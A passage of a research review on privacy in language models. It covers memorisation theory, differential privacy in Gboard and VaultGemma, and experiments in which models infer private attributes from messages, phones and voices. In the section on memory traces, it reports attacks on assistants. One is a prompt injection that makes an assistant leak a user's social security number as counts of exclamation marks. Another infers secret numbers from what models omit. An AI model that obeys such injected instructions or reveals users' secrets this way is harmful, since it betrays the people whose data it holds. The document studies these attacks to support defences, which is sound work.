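Suppose an operator trains a model on 1,000 emails. Three quarters of the operator's email belongs to common kinds. Another 20% comes from 200 uncommon kinds, each making up one email in 1,000, and the last 5% comes from 5,000 very rare kinds, each making up one email in 100,000. A kind with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once among $n$ emails with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, which is 37% for an uncommon kind and 1% for a very rare one. The training set will therefore contain about 74 emails that are the only example of an uncommon kind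 and about 50 that are the only example of a very rare kind.

Memorising the 74 labels lets the model handle 74 kinds of email that each make up 0.1% of future mail, a gain of 7.4 percentage points. Memorising the other 50 gains 0.05 points. But the model cannot distinguish the two groups, because each of these emails appeared only once. To gain the 7.4 points, it has to memorise all 124 labels, including those of the 50 highly unusual emails. These may well be the most sensitive in the archive, such as one from a man asking whether his ex-wife can still see his location through their old family contract.

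Feldman's theorem puts this in general form. In the simplest version, any learning method satisfies

$$\text{error} \geq \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times m$$

where $m$ is the expected number of one-off training examples that the finished model labels wrongly, and $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once. In the email example, $\tau_1$ is about $0.6/n$. Feldman's own illustration has 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. There $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$ and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. A model that fails to fit them loses about seven percentage points of accuracy. The cost almost disappears if no kinds have a frequency near $1/n$, because one-off examples are then nearly always freaks and the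 model can safely ignore them.

Some experimental evidence, mainly from images, supports the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later identified memorised examples in standard image collections and found that removing them from the training data made models significantly less accurate. They also found many cases where removing one unusual training image made the model fail on one similar test image.

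Next-token prediction is a form of classification in which the preceding words are the example and the next token is its label. The argument therefore carries over loosely, and it explains well why a model should memorise a rare place name or an obscure fact. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare cases can also help a model to combine features. But the theorem concerns labels, and a model can remember that an email belongs with the legal department without remembering its text. Feldman points to later work showing that for some kinds of data an accurate learner has to retain information about whole examples, though according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets.

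Feldman's theorem explains why ordinary training memorises private details, but it gives no reason to think that a call summariser needs them. Memorising is necessary only for accuracy on the task that the developer has chosen. A customer's phone number helps a model to predict future text that contains the same number, but an operator that wants call summaries does not need that ability. The operator can mask the numbers, or penalise the model for learning them, as the TRAP experiments did with little loss of performance.

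### How many bits a parameter can store

A model has a finite number of parameters, so it can memorise only a limited amount. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates this limit by treating memorisation as compression. If a trained model can be used to encode a text in fewer bits than a good general model of the language, it must hold information about that particular text. The paper calls the number of bits saved "unintended memorisation". This measure is meant to exclude general knowledge, such as the arithmetic a model may have learned if it correctly continues "2 to the power of 100 is".

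To find the capacity, the researchers trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

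The constant depends on the set-up. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits in a test with random labels. The figure of 3.6 bits is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate for the models Morris and colleagues tested.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits. Morris and colleagues cite one model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Spread evenly over that text, the capacity is about 0.002 bits per token, or 0.2 bits for a 100-token message. A random nine-digit customer number contains 29.9 bits, so on average the model retains almost nothing about a message. Morris and colleagues accordingly predict that a standard membership inference attack, which uses only the model's loss, does no better than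 guessing on an average text once a model has trained on more than about 100 tokens per parameter. They tested their formula on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and most of its predictions were close.

None of this protects a particular person's messages, because models do not spread their capacity evenly across their training data. The same 28.8 billion bits would hold more than 900 million nine-digit numbers, not counting the bits needed to record whose they are. When Morris and colleagues trained a model on English web text without duplicates, the passages it memorised most were those with the rarest words. The model reproduced one sequence of Japanese words in full from a single token. In a message archive, the most memorised messages might be those of the only customer who writes in Tigrinya, or the only one who names a rare disease.

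The average is also much less reassuring for fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune by adding an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while leaving the original model unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per adapter parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and treats its capacity figures as lower bounds. At that rate, an adapter with ten million parameters would hold 20 million bits. For a training set of 10,000 customer calls, that is 2,000 bits per call, enough to store more than sixty customer numbers for each one. Even when a capacity estimate shows that a model cannot memorise all its training data, the model may still have memorised any particular record.

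### Limiting the influence of one record

Differential privacy addresses individual records directly. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. It is a property of the training procedure, which must involve some randomness, and not of the finished model. Take two sets of training data, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other does not. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

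$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The inequality must hold in both directions. When $\varepsilon$ is small, training produces almost the same range of models with the record as without it, so someone studying the model can learn little about whether the record was included. The term $\delta$ allows for very unlikely outcomes that break the $e^{\varepsilon}$ limit, and developers keep $\delta$ far below one divided by the number of records.

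If an attacker starts with even odds that a certain complaint was in the training data, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, ignoring $\delta$. The same factor limits extraction. If a model not trained on a particular nine-digit number has a one-in-a-billion chance of outputting it in reply to some prompt, training on the number can multiply that chance by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

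| ε | Factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ | A 50% suspicion can rise to | A one-in-a-billion output can rise to |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 in a billion |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 7.4 in a billion |
| 9 | 8,100 | 99.99% | 8 in a million |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | practically 100% | certainty |

An ε of 9 therefore guarantees almost nothing against membership inference, but it is still a real obstacle to extracting a random number. These guarantees are worst-case upper limits on an attack's success, and actual attacks usually achieve much less. Their advantage over a canary test is that they cover every record and every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

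### Training with clipped gradients and added noise

The usual way to achieve this for neural networks is a modified form of ordinary training called DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. A gradient is the list of changes to the parameters that would most quickly reduce the loss on an example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters accordingly. DP-SGD proceeds as follows:

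1. It picks a batch at random, so that nobody can know which steps used a given record.
2. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length $C$ down to that length.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise to every parameter's total, with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$.
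5. It divides by the batch size $B$, updates the model and repeats, while a separate calculation keeps track of the privacy lost over all the steps.

In one formula, the update uses

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Clipping prevents any one record, however unusual, from moving the total gradient by more than $C$. The noise hides a change of that size, which makes it hard for the model to memorise a secret that appears in only one record. The model can still learn a pattern shared by thousands of records, because their gradients point the same way and add up.

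Feldman's argument implies that a model prevented from learning one-off secrets will also fail to learn useful one-off examples. Feldman cites a 2017 experiment in which private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, which are mostly alike, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, which are more varied. Other researchers found that accuracy fell more for groups with few examples in the data. For a phone company, those groups might be customers who speak a minority language or a strong dialect.

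A larger batch eases the conflict, since the noise stays the same while the sum of the gradients grows. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a direct test on Google's phone keyboard. One model was trained on 500 phones at a time with a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.54, and another on 6,500 phones with $\sigma$ of 7. After averaging, the noise is practically the same in both (0.54/500 ≈ 7/6,500), and the models were about equally good. But the second run added thirteen times as much noise to the sum, so each phone's contribution was better hidden. Strong privacy therefore reduces model quality much less for a company with millions of users than for one with a few thousand call transcripts, which may be why differential privacy did so badly in the fine-tuning experiments.

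### What counts as one record

In differential privacy, the developer decides what counts as a record, or protected unit. It may be a sequence of tokens, a message, a conversation or everything one user has written. The value of ε means little unless the reader knows which unit was chosen.

Take a user with 1,000 messages in the training data, and suppose the developer protects each message at ε = 0.1. For any single message this is an excellent guarantee. To cover the whole user, one has to compare training on all 1,000 messages with training on none of them. Removing them one at a time multiplies the probabilities by up to $e^{0.1}$ at each step, so after 1,000 steps the factor is

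$$\left(e^{0.1}\right)^{1000} = e^{100} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{43}$$

The simple bound for the user is ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. The bound on δ also becomes extremely large. The guarantee therefore no longer rules out the possibility that the model leaks everything about the user, although this does not prove that it does.

The user's protection weakens as more messages reveal the same secret. A password that she sent once keeps the full protection of ε = 0.1. If she mentioned an operation in twelve messages, the bound for those twelve is ε = 1.2, or a factor of 3.3, which is still fairly good. But her habits, her style and the state of her marriage may show in hundreds of messages, and the guarantee is then close to useless. It is equally weak for habits that show only across many call records.

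The remedy is to define the privacy guarantee per user from the start. The developer clips the combined contribution of a user's messages, so that someone with 1,000 messages can influence the model no more than someone with ten. This requires more noise or more users for the same ε.

### Two people's secrets in one conversation

Even protection for whole users has a gap, because other people's messages can reveal a user's private information. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob replies by asking about custody of the children, and later he tells Charlie. If a developer deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages still reveal the divorce. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob removes his question about custody but leaves his conversation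 with Charlie, in which Alice took no part.

User-level differential privacy guarantees that the model would be nearly the same if one user, Alice, had contributed no messages to the training data. This gives her little protection when Bob's messages contain her secret. Brown and colleagues conclude that text has no clear private unit. People write about one another, so a secret rarely corresponds to exactly one message, user or conversation. To protect each secret, a developer would first have to recognise every passage that refers to it. Differential privacy was attractive partly because it avoided that task.

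When a secret appears in the data of $k$ users, the simple bound rises to $k\varepsilon$, so the guarantee weakens as more people share the secret. Brown and colleagues argue that a secret known to many people can still need protection. Their example is the Panama Papers, leaked files on offshore companies that more than 300 journalists discussed among themselves for a year before publication. At $\varepsilon = 2$ per user, the bound for 300 journalists would be 600, although the investigation was no less confidential because so many journalists took part.

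The same problem would arise for an operator that trained a model on phone calls. If each customer is one unit, a friend who uses a different network has no unit of her own. Her words count as part of the customer's data, and if she talks to thirty customers, her secrets may be in thirty units. Making each call a unit protects both speakers equally, but only for what they say in that one call.

The argument is convincing for gossip, illness and family trouble, which people discuss with several others, but weaker for passwords and card numbers, which usually stay in one or two places. Brown and colleagues accept that training with differential privacy is better for users than training without it, and that actual leakage is often well below the mathematical bound. But they object to calling the result "privacy-preserving". They would train shared models only on text that people meant for the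 public, and they see promise in adapting a model to private messages on the user's own device, for that user alone.

### Google's keyboard models

Gboard, the keyboard app on many Android phones, is the best-documented case of differential privacy in everyday communication. Google has used federated learning since 2017, for Gboard and for suggested replies in Google Messages, according to *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022). Federated learning alone does not limit what the finished model memorises, so Google added clipping and noise.

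Google used DP-FTRL rather than the related DP-SGD, whose usual guarantee relies on picking participants at random. A phone takes part only when it is charging and on an unmetered connection, which Google cannot control. DP-FTRL clips the update from each phone and adds noise to the running total of all updates. It needs no random selection, but its guarantee weakens each time the same phone takes part, so timers on the phones kept them from returning too soon. The German model for re-ranking suggested words, for example, trained for 1,170 rounds, and any one phone took part in at most five of them.

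Xu and colleagues report ε between 5.13 and 9.56 for seven such re-ranking models, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The unit of protection is the device, so the guarantee covers everything one phone contributed, but a person who types on a phone and a tablet counts as two units. The calculation also leaves out the modest privacy loss from trying different training settings.

Quality changed little. In live tests, people typed between 0.3% and 0.8% faster with the new re-ranking models than with the ones they replaced. The fairest comparison is for next-word prediction in American English, where the previous model was also a neural network but had no differential privacy. The private model's accuracy was 0.11% higher, but users picked its suggestions 0.39% less often. However, Google first trained the new models on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training on users' phones in one test. That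 step may explain some of the good results, so the tests do not isolate the noise's effect on quality.

These models are also tiny, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, and they predict common words, which requires little of Feldman's long tail of rare examples. For measurements of memorisation, Xu and colleagues cite a 2020 Google study that used the canary method on an earlier keyboard model, trained with clipping and noise but without a formal guarantee. For the newer models, they rely on the mathematical bound.

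Google has since tried a new system that trains inside trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor designed to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a live test with an English model. It measures privacy loss in zCDP, where lower is also better. The new model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in use. By a standard conversion, these correspond to ε of at most about 4.7 and 8.3 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Typing speed and the share of words users corrected did not change noticeably, and training took three weeks instead of two months. This is a clear improvement over the 2023 method, although an ε of 4.7 still allows a factor of about 110.

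### VaultGemma

Keyboard models cannot do tasks such as summarising a phone call, so VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in 2025, is a better test of whether the method works for large language models. Google trained it with DP-SGD from the start, on the 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text it had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

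The noise required very large batches of about 518,000 sequences each, for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement, noise also makes training less stable.

To measure memorisation, the developers ran a 50-token continuation test, like the one Borkar and colleagues used, on about a million random samples of the training text. They found no match, even allowing for differences of up to 10%, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models they tested had memorised a detectable amount. From this result, one can be fairly confident that the true match rate is below about three in a million. The test would miss a fact that a model had learned and expressed in other words, which the HUBBLE experiments found to be possible.

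The loss of ability was considerable. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, released in 2019.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

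VaultGemma's developers put private training about five years behind ordinary training. VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on trivia, which requires facts that may occur only a few times in the training data. Feldman's argument would lead us to expect this. But Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

The ε of 2.0 applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks beside Gboard's 5 to 9. For somebody whose writing fills five sequences, the simple bound is ε = 10, which is weaker than the guarantee for any of Gboard's seven re-ranking models. The training data could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a passage in seven sequences, the bound is ε = 14, which corresponds to a factor of e^14,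 or more than a million. A sequence is a defensible unit for web text, in which authors are hard to identify, but it would be a poor one for an archive of messages, where the company knows who wrote what.

An operator would be more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents Google's tools for fine-tuning Gemma models privately. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. The VaultGemma report warns that the original model may already have memorised personal details from the web, which private fine-tuning does not erase.

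### Facts that come from the prompt

Differentially private training protects only the training data, so its guarantee does not cover a call transcript in a prompt. If a woman tells her sister on the phone that she has stopped drinking wine and started taking folic acid, a model can still put "pregnant" in its summary of the call, even if her past messages had no influence on its training (ε = 0).

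Private training can even help the model to do this. The link between folic acid and pregnancy appears in the writing of thousands of people and depends little on any one person's messages, so the model can still learn it despite clipping and noise. The model can then apply the pattern to someone whose words were never in its training data.

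## Experiments on inferring private facts from messages and metadata

Suppose a woman texts a friend: "Monday's no good, the lights go out at four in the morning and I'll be asleep by lunch. Friday at six sharp? I have to do my shot first and I don't want to go low on the tram again." The message names no place or illness, and software that looks for names, addresses and account numbers would find nothing to mask. But the details suggest both where she lives and what illness she has. Basel turns off its street lights at four on a Monday morning to open its carnival, and the city has trams. An injection timed to a meal and a fear of "going low" suggest insulin, and therefore diabetes.

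Each clue is weak by itself, since many cities have trams and people inject many kinds of medicine, but together they leave few other explanations. As in the folic acid example, a model needs only general knowledge to work this out, so defences against memorisation do not help.

### The first systematic test

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the public comments of real Reddit users and asked for personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The prompt told the model to act as an investigator, reason through the text and then give three guesses. The best model got about 85% of attributes right with its first guess and about 95% within three. It also worked far faster and more cheaply than a person. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) still uses an adapted version of the prompt.

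People had labelled the correct answers by reading the same profiles, so the scores cover only facts that a careful human reader could also find. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) adds two objections to experiments of this kind. The experiments use clean text chosen because it contains personal clues, whereas most of what people write reveals little. They also give the model a fixed list of attributes to infer, although a real attacker may not know what there is to find. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but both objections still apply to some newer experiments.

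### Assistants that write on a user's behalf

An assistant that answers messages for its user can give other people clues to the user's private attributes. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with five current models. Each model received an invented user's saved memories and a routine request from someone else, for instance about a hotel booking or a company dinner, and drafted the user's reply. The memories consisted of 27 harmless statements and three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. Another model then read only the reply and made at most three guesses about the user's private attributes.

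The researchers counted only cases in which the assistant could fulfil the request without using the sensitive records. They also repeated every case without those records, to find out how often the guesser would name the attribute anyway, and subtracted that rate:

$$\text{leakage} = \Pr[\text{guessed} \mid \text{records in memory}] - \Pr[\text{guessed} \mid \text{no records}]$$

The table shows how often at least one of five replies named the attribute outright, and how often at least one let the guesser identify it, after the subtraction. The privacy instruction told the assistant not to overshare sensitive information and to include only what the recipient needed.

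| Assistant | Named | Guessed | Named, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

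The instruction nearly eliminated open disclosure in most of the models, but much of the leakage through inference remained. In one example, the assistant asks a travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. It never mentions diabetes, but the coordinator, a work contact, can guess the diagnosis. Asking whether the room has a refrigerator would have met the same need.

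Removing the name of the condition from the stored records made almost no difference. For GPT-6.1 Sol with the privacy instruction, the guesser's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when most of the records named the condition. A list of glucose monitors and insulin was enough for the assistant to work out what the user might need. Giving the model more time to reason did not reliably help either.

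These percentages probably overstate the risk in an ordinary exchange. They count the worst of five replies, but a user sends only one, and a hotel clerk has no instructions to look for private attributes. One memory in ten concerned the sensitive attribute, and Huang and colleagues chose attributes that affect what people eat, spend or need. The comparison between how often replies named the attribute and how often it could be guessed is more reliable, because both figures come from the same replies. A company that checks only whether its assistant mentions a diagnosis will miss most of this leakage.

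### Traces of memories in unrelated output

A memory may also change a model's output in ways that no human reader would notice. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. They put a random selection from fifteen possible memories about one user into the prompt and asked for routine pieces of writing. They trained a small model to tell from the writing whether a particular memory had been in the prompt. For comparison, they asked another language model to look for open mentions of the memories in the writing.

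The trained classifier detected 63.8% of the memories that were present but wrongly flagged 31.9% of those that were absent. The difference between these rates, 0.319, is its advantage over guessing. The ordinary judge detected 8.2% with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, an advantage of only 0.058. When the researchers set the classifier to the same false-alarm rate as the judge, it detected 14.0%.

If each memory were present half the time, the classifier would be right about two-thirds of the time when it reported one. That is better than chance, but weak evidence that somebody is pregnant. Some memories, such as a request for four days' leave, also appeared openly in the output, so the average does not measure hidden traces alone. The attacker also needs a list of possible memories and many sample outputs from the same model. The experiment is good evidence that stored memories leave detectable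 traces, but it covers one user profile and does not show that a stranger could read someone's memories from an email.

The results for short numbers were much stronger. Fairoze and colleagues told eight models to keep a number secret, then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of two-digit numbers. Models tend to leave the secret number out of their answers, so an attacker can infer it from what is missing. With the most revealing prompts, the attack recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude. On Claude, a long and emphatic secrecy instruction raised the attack's accuracy per digit from 5% to 64%, compared with 10% for guessing. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing, which is reassuring for an assistant that mostly writes emails.

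An attacker who can insert instructions into the conversation is even more successful. In one test, an inserted instruction made a personal assistant express each digit of its user's US social security number as a number of exclamation marks. The researchers recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude and 29 of 70 with Gemini, although neither model gave the number when asked for it directly.

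### Contacts, calendars and photos on real phones

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) studied real people, whereas the experiments on assistants relied on invented users. The study recruited 465 adults in the United States, who installed an app called PRIVA-SEE on their own phones. The app collected up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location and ten photos. It picked photos likely to be sensitive, such as those in folders with "private" in the name. Two open models from Meta's Llama family then drafted inferences about the owner, and a further step selected the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate.

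The participants rated 48.8% of these inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. Some of the correct inferences were very specific. For example, the system identified one participant's ADHD and the medicine they took for it. In other cases, it inferred a pregnancy from a calendar entry about an ultrasound, and inferred that the owner of a contact list was Mormon from the organisation names in it.

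Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that large data brokers were right about age and gender only 24.4% of the time. The comparison is unfair because a broker had to give an answer on those two traits, whereas PRIVA-SEE could choose its five best claims about anything. About a quarter of its inferences concerned location, which the phone had partly supplied, and a statement such as "you are a homeowner with a moderate to high income" fits many people. Only the participants judged accuracy. However, PRIVA-SEE used ordinary models, ten photos and less than three minutes per person, and an advertising company could use stronger models and far more data and time.

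The app read no messages or call records, but a contact list reveals a lot about a person's communications and about other people. One kind of entry the researchers found useful had a first and last name, with "Tinder" in the organisation field. Nearly a quarter of the inferences concerned the user "or someone close to them", and those friends and relatives had not installed the app.

Before and after using the app, participants said how comfortable they would be sharing each type of data with a social media company. Comfort fell for all four types, most for photos and least for contacts, which few people had wanted to share before using the app. Afterwards, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people had become more willing to share. Participants stated these intentions minutes after an unsettling demonstration, and the researchers did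 not check what they later did with their phones.

### What a model infers from a voice

During a phone call, a model that processes sound directly receives the speaker's voice as well as the words. Microsoft's own *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) states that Phi-4-Multimodal, a small model that accepts text, images and speech, inferred sensitive attributes in 27% of test prompts. The rate fell to 0.4% when a system message (a developer's standing instructions to the model) prohibited such inferences.

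Microsoft's testers prepared hundreds of recordings in various voices. Each contained a harmless statement, such as "Fire is hot", followed by an explicit request to infer one of twelve attributes, including age, medical conditions, religion and trade union membership. GPT-4 judged whether the answer contained an inference. Qwen2-Audio, a competing model, made one in 49% of cases. The test measured how often a model complied with the request, but not how often its inferences were right or how often it would make them without being asked.

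Many of the twelve attributes may be impossible to infer from a voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) distinguishes traits that a listener could plausibly hear in a voice from "ungrounded" ones that sound alone cannot reveal, such as religious beliefs, occupation or personality. Phi-4-Multimodal most often inferred country or region of origin, which an accent may suggest, and personality, which OpenAI counts as ungrounded.

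The drop to 0.4% shows that an instruction works well against a direct request, at least of the kind Microsoft tested, but it is not a guarantee. With hundreds of prompts, 0.4% is a handful of answers at most, and a separate team at Microsoft found the model easier to mislead through persuasion or a manipulated context. The model is also freely available, so anyone who wants the inferences can run it without the instruction. Because the instruction removes nothing from the recording, a speaker's apparent age or origin can still influence a model's answer without being mentioned, much as diabetes influenced the assistants' answers in *InferPriv*.

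The wording of such an instruction also matters. The one in *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), which covers eight sensitive attributes, tells models to avoid speculative inferences "unless they are crucial for the task", so its effect depends on what the model treats as crucial. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) combined an audio model with a text model and inferred more from real recordings and recent television dramas than simpler methods did. Dramas are a doubtful substitute for phone calls, because scriptwriters make it clear to the audience who each character is. The paper also reports that defences in the model and in the audio data both reduced the inferences.

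### Call records, location traces and group chats

There is little evidence about the metadata that operators hold. A limited search found no public experiment in which a large model inferred private facts from call records.

*What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) comes closest for location. It uses a week of movements from phones in Shenzhen, covering 666,390 people after filtering, and replaces the places with neutral labels before a model receives them. But the model is given personal attributes and predicts where someone will go next, which is the reverse of attribute inference. If knowing a person's age improves the prediction, movements must contain some information about age, because statistical dependence works in both directions. That would not show how accurately a model could infer age from movements, and it might hardly be able to do so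 at all.

Identifying people from location traces does not require a large model. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) cites an earlier large measurement study by Zang and Bolot, *Anonymization of location data does not work*. AI agents might increase the scale by analysing thousands of traces, where an investigator used to analyse one.

The only evidence for group chats is indirect and comes from conversations between two parties. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine attributes, or 43% of those on the researchers' list, from each of 240 invented conversations. Some attributes came up significantly more often in these conversations than in HOPE, an existing collection of counselling conversations, and others less often, which is a reason for caution about every result that relies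 on synthetic text. Group chats also contain clues that none of these experiments cover. If five people write "congratulations" and one asks about the due date, a model can infer something about a member who has written nothing.

### Rewriting and anonymising text

Staab and colleagues found in 2023 that the usual anonymisation did not stop models from inferring personal attributes. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, repeated the test on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, a much larger and more natural collection. They used a Llama model to remove messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked the same model to infer each person's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

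The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The first 5% of a person's history already contained most of the information about country and gender.

The country score is less impressive than it looks because a history written in Portuguese very probably belongs to the Brazilian group. It is also unclear whether the researchers removed the names of people and places. They mention this in their introduction, but in their methods section they use name detection only to measure what people had disclosed. The results for gender and age are therefore better evidence of what can still be inferred after somebody deletes the obvious statements.

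Rewriting a text can prevent more inferences than deleting details from it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to rewrite short texts so that a model could no longer infer private facts from them. Participants did little better than chance at anticipating these inferences, and their rewrites prevented them in 28% of cases. They did better than Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces sensitive details, but worse than ChatGPT. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective, while making the text more general worked better.

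The message from Basel shows why. "They switch off the street lamps before dawn on Monday" changes the words but keeps the clue. "Monday's no good, I have a very early start. Friday at six sharp?" leaves out the carnival, the injection and the tram, and still tells the friend everything she needs to arrange dinner. But the friend may want to know about the carnival, and text loses some of its warmth and usefulness when every detail is removed.

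Newer tools automate the removal of revealing clues from text. One model guesses private attributes and identifies the clues it used, then another generalises or removes them, and the two repeat this until the guesses fail. This protects against models about as capable as the one doing the guessing, but once the text is released, someone can try again later with a better model.

Huang and colleagues suggest using a rewriter of this kind on an assistant's outgoing replies, or giving the assistant only the memories that a task requires. They tested neither, but the second idea has a clear advantage because a reply cannot reveal a record that the model never received, which was the situation in their control runs. In practice, the filter that selects memories would also have to recognise indirect evidence. The researchers wrote the harmless memories to be independent of the sensitive attributes,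 but a real user's shopping list would not be independent of them.

### Rare traits and wrong inferences

A high success rate in an experiment can still mean that most of the people a system identifies are innocent bystanders. Take an operator with 100,000 subscribers, of whom 1%, or 1,000 people, have a gambling problem. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of those who have the problem, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 90% of those who don't. It flags 900 of the 1,000 gamblers, and also 9,900 of the other 99,000 customers. The chance that a flagged customer really has the problem is

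$$\Pr[\text{trait} \mid \text{flagged}] = \frac{900}{900 + 9{,}900} \approx 8.3\%$$

For even half of the flags to be right, the share of other customers the classifier wrongly flags would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

More evidence quickly improves the odds if it is independent. A second, equally good test based on unrelated evidence would flag 810 of the 900 gamblers and 990 of the 9,900 others, so 45% of those flagged twice would have the problem. After a third such test, the figure would be 88%. This is the best argument for worrying about metadata that accumulates for months, even if each inference from it is poor.

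But the errors of large models are often not independent. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of their model's explanations and found that it associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with the young. It classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistanis as being from other countries, often the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. If a woman asks about software every day, each new message reinforces such a model's mistaken classification of her as a man.

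Models may also guess facts about a writer without any evidence. *DAIQ* (2025) audits this by giving models a single question that contains no demographic information and asking them to describe the person who wrote it. Any description is unfounded, even if it is correct.

Wrong inferences can do as much damage as right ones. If the operator in the example demanded a deposit from everyone it flagged, 9,900 customers would have to pay because of a problem they don't have, and most would never learn why. In the PRIVA-SEE study, participants felt comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The most common cause of error was a false assumption about income, often because the model inferred it from a person's neighbourhood. One participant, who was short of money, worried that the tax authority or a burglar might believe the false inference.

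This also limits what one can conclude from *InferPriv*. Its percentages measure how often users who have an attribute reveal it. A hotel could not use them to work out what share of the guests who ask for a refrigerator have diabetes, which is probably less than half.

### Has research concentrated on the wrong risk?

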